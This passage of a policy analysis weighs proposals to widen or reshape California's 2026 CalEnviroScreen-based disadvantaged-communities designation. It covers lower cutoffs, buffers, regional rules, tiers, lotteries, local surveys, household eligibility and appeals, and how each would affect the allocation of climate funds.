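Bay Area groups, whose neighbourhoods had done badly in the new scores, wanted more tracts on the list. Brightline Defense asked CalEPA to add tracts with the top 35 percent of scores, tracts within half a mile of those in the top quarter, and tracts that had qualified under version 3.0. The San Francisco Environment Department's *Proposed Amendments to CalEPA's 2026 Disadvantaged Communities Designation* (2026) asks for either the 35 percent cutoff or the half-mile radius. The Bay Area Legislative Caucus (2026) also asked for more ways for tracts to qualify. CalEPA adopted none of these proposals.

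It objects to a broad threshold because the same money would have to cover more places. The state expects another $8 billion in auction proceeds through 2030, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Report shows how billions of Cap-and-Invest dollars continue to benefit California communities* (2026). If the 25 percent minimum applied to all of it, designated communities would share at least $2 billion.

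| Rule | Tracts | Average share of $2 billion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter only | 2,259 | $885,000 | |
| 2026 designation, without tribal lands | 2,704 | $740,000 | −16% |
| Top 35 percent, without carried-over tracts | About 3,160 | $632,000 | −29% |

Brightline Defense replies that projects still have to compete for money and that agencies already spend far more than the law requires. It reports that 48 percent of the fund goes to designated communities and more than 75 percent to "priority populations", a wider category that includes low-income communities and households elsewhere. The legal minimum for priority populations is 35 percent. Utility Dive, citing the state's 2026 annual report, puts their share at 76 percent. The share was lower in 2024, at about 63 percent ($1.2 billion of $1.9 billion in newly implemented funds), according to California Climate Investments'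 *2025 Annual Report Fact Sheet* (2025).

So the legal minimum isn't what limits spending in designated communities. But if designation roughly doubles a tract's funding, extending it to 900 more tracts would probably take money from others. At 48 percent of $8 billion, the top quarter of tracts would average $1.7 million each. To keep that average with a 35 percent cutoff, agencies would have to put about 67 percent of the fund into designated tracts. Part of that increase would happen automatically, because the added tracts already get some climate money. The rest would have to come from places still off the list, some of them poor.

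A longer list of designated tracts also gives agencies more freedom to meet the minimum in the least burdened ones. If those tracts are in cities with better-staffed governments, the worst-off places could lose more than the averages indicate.

### Who a lower cutoff or a buffer would reach

According to Brightline Defense, a 35 percent cutoff would raise the number of qualifying Bay Area tracts from 110 to 241. It would add about 900 tracts statewide, so roughly six tracts elsewhere would qualify for each new one in the Bay Area. The Bay Area has 19 percent of California's tracts, but its share of the list would rise only from 4.9 to 7.6 percent. The lower cutoff would reduce undercoverage among tracts just below the old one, but it would be an inefficient way to address San Francisco's particular problems.

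Brightline Defense also suggests, as an alternative, designating the top quarter of tracts on the population half of the score alone. This would better target poor tracts whose moderate pollution lowers their overall score. But it would also designate some poor places with fairly clean air, which would change the designation's purpose.

State law already reserves 5 percent of the fund for low-income communities and households within half a mile of a designated community. The buffer proposals would give whole neighbouring tracts full status with no income test, so a rich tract beside a poor one would qualify. They would also favour cities, because a half-mile band around a square tract 0.3 miles wide covers about 15 times the tract's area, while the same band around a rural tract 10 miles wide covers about a fifth of it. A buffer makes most sense for pollution that drifts across boundaries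 and least for poverty, which can differ sharply between neighbouring streets.

San Francisco's departments also asked CalEPA to round scores to the nearest whole number, which would allow a Chinatown tract at 74.52 to qualify. Rounding would lower the cutoff from 75 to 74.5 and admit about 45 tracts statewide. The next tract down, at about 74.4, would then narrowly miss the cutoff, as the Chinatown tract does now.

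Some advocates did not back a longer list. The California Environmental Justice Alliance's *Preliminary 2026 Designation of Disadvantaged Communities* (2026), a letter from four organisations, makes no recommendation on the 35 percent cutoff or on a rule that would admit the top 10 percent of tracts in each region. The organisations had not seen data or modelling for most of the options and couldn't tell whether any would reach more overburdened communities, including rural ones.

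The regional rule is worth testing. If the nine-county Bay Area counted as one region, at least 176 of its tracts would qualify, 66 more than now qualify on their scores. That would cost the fund much less than adding 900 tracts. But it would also guarantee places to regions that are better off than the rest of the state, which would increase leakage there.

Legislators have considered a narrower addition for rural areas. A bill described in the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1600* (2026) would authorise CalEPA to designate farmworker communities that meet certain requirements. The bill had passed the Assembly and was before a Senate committee in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1600* (2026). A named category can cover a group the score misses without lowering the cutoff for everyone, but other groups would then need enough political support to get their own category.

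### Tiers and lotteries

Huynh and colleagues mention tiered funding and weighted lotteries as other ways to allow for uncertainty, but they tested neither.

Medicare moved to tiers in 2024, when its ACO REACH model replaced a single $30 increase with steps of $30, $20 and $10. A provider group then lost $10 a month, instead of $30, for each patient who narrowly missed the top tenth of need scores. This reduces undercoverage just below the old cutoff, but it costs Medicare more, and some of the extra money will go to people who need it less.

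Paying in tiers makes each mistake smaller, but it doesn't make mistakes rarer. For example, if a single cutoff is worth $900,000 to a tract and a small change in the formula drops 45 tracts below it, those tracts lose about $40 million in total. If the state instead splits the $900,000 into three equal steps at three different cutoffs, the same change will drop about 45 tracts below each one. The total loss is the same, but it is spread over 135 tracts that lose $300,000 each. That is probably fairer when nobody can say which tracts belong above the line. Tiers work for payments that an agency can divide, but not for a project such as a water treatment plant, which is of little use to a town unless it is built in full.

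A weighted lottery could give each tract a chance that depends on how many models select it:

Chance of designation = number of models that select the tract ÷ number of models

In a lottery among the audit's eight versions of CES, a tract that all eight select would be certain to be designated, and one that two select would have a one-in-four chance. Each version designates about a quarter of tracts, so the lottery would too, on average. It would therefore avoid the dilution that comes from designating every tract that any version selects.

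A lottery would deny funds to some strong candidates by chance. A tract that seven of the eight versions select would still miss out one time in eight. Each group's expected undercoverage would equal its average across the eight versions, so a lottery can't correct a bias that all of them share. Frequent draws would even out the luck over time but disrupt projects that need several years of funding.

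A lottery would also improve the evidence, because researchers could compare winning and losing tracts that had the same odds. They could then estimate how much designation benefits tracts well above the present cutoff, whereas regression discontinuity only estimates the effect near the cutoff.

### Smaller areas and local surveys

California's vaccine programme left out many low-scoring tracts because it allocated doses by ZIP code. Targeting block groups, which are smaller than tracts, would let a small poor area qualify even if the areas around it are better off.

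Some of the tools for targeting smaller areas exist. LCI's *Q2 2026 ICARP Programmatic Updates and Staff Report* (2026), from a California planning office, describes a state climate-vulnerability platform that can now produce a report for a single block group. Designating block groups would miss fewer poor pockets, but data for smaller areas are noisier, so more areas would be wrongly included or excluded at random. Shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates toward a broader average, would prevent some of those mistakes but would also leave out some poor pockets.

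Communities could instead supply their own data. The California Environmental Justice Alliance letter asks CalEPA to accept local income surveys where census figures do not show a small community's poverty. Its signatories describe this problem as a consistent obstacle for unincorporated places in the San Joaquin and Coachella valleys. The State Water Resources Control Board already uses such surveys in its grant programme.

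A survey of median income would not be enough for CES, because the index uses the poverty rate instead. Even if a survey moved a tract from the 60th to the 95th percentile for poverty, the average for the population half of the index would rise by only 3.5 points. Surveys could help more with the separate "low-income community" status, which depends on median household income and has its own reserved money.

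Surveys also tend to correct only the errors that make a town look richer than it is, because no town will pay for a survey to show that it is richer than the census suggests. They should therefore reduce undercoverage but cause some leakage. The state would probably have to fund them, or the poorest places would go without.

### Eligibility for individual households

Household eligibility is the most direct way to reach poor people who live outside poor areas. CalEPA counts low-income households as a priority population wherever in California they live. The law reserves only 5 percent of the fund for low-income communities and households statewide, but agencies spend much more than that on them. Brightline Defense's figures imply that over a quarter of the money goes to priority populations outside designated communities (more than 75 percent for all priority populations, minus 48 percent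 for designated communities). The figures don't separate households from communities, so it is unclear how much reaches poor households in well-off areas.

How much each group gains from letting missed households apply depends on who applies successfully. In a hypothetical case, two groups each have 1,000 poor households, and designated tracts miss 200 in group A and 600 in group B. If half of the missed households in each group apply successfully, undercoverage falls from 20 to 10 percent in group A and from 60 to 30 percent in group B, so the gap halves from 40 to 20 percentage points. If only a quarter succeed in group B, perhaps because of language or fear of officials, its undercoverage falls only to 45 percent and the gap is still 35 points. Medicare's 2025 formula has a similar limit, because it misses poor patients who never enrolled in Medicaid or the drug subsidy.

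Checking each household's income should reduce leakage, though it takes staff and paperwork. Household eligibility suits benefits that go to individual homes, such as insulation or the house-raising in the Gloucester City simulation. Neighbours share the same outdoor air, so programmes to reduce pollution would still need area targeting.

### Appeals and community oversight

CalEPA has a working appeal route, but only for tribes. A tribe can ask for consultation and submit documents showing that it controls a piece of land. Five tribes asked to add land to the 2022 map, and land added through earlier consultations remains on the 2026 map. These cases are much easier to settle than a dispute over a CES score because CalEPA has to decide only who controls the land, not how disadvantaged its residents are.

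Everyone else can only comment, and a comment doesn't oblige CalEPA to rule on a particular tract. The agency's website lists 41 numbered submissions on the 2026 designation, and the final designation has the same categories and tract counts as the preliminary one.

OEHHA's check of Bayview-Hunters Point found two errors in the tract's data, which is good evidence that appeals could reduce undercoverage caused by faulty records. But because CES ranks tracts against each other, an appeal that moves one tract into the top quarter pushes another out, unless the state keeps both on the list and spreads the money slightly more thinly. Appeals would also favour places with organisations able to prepare a case. An agency could offset this by reviewing suspicious results without waiting for a complaint. Checking all 183 tracts that moved sharply between versions would be manageable.

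Huynh and colleagues recommend an external advisory committee of experts and local community leaders, who might notice harms that the agency's staff miss. The National Academies recommend checking each step of an index's development both statistically and with communities.

The closest thing California has tried is the "co-design" of CES 5.0 with eight community organisations, which led to the indicators for diabetes and small air toxic sites. CalEPA's press release *California releases CalEnviroScreen 5.0 to identify and prioritize pollution-burdened communities* (2026) includes a quotation, chosen by the agency, from Ivana Castellanos of Physicians for Social Responsibility-Los Angeles, one of the eight organisations, who says the process "helped to build trust". Six weeks later, the same organisation signed the California Environmental Justice Alliance letter, whose signatories had found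 that the designation left out polluted and vulnerable tracts in the communities they serve.

The two statements are compatible because partners helped to choose indicators, but the agencies kept control of the weights, the formula and the cutoff, which also determine who qualifies. Co-design can reduce undercoverage where an index lacks an indicator for a local hazard. It may also make the index favour the concerns of the groups that take part. No published analysis compares who gained and lost from the two new indicators.

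In its letter, the alliance asks CalEPA to publish the analysis behind each option before changing the designation. It also asks the agency to show which agencies use the designation, for which grants, and whether it affects only eligibility or also an application's score. This would cost less than a new committee, and it would let residents see what access to funding they would lose from a change of status before the state makes it.
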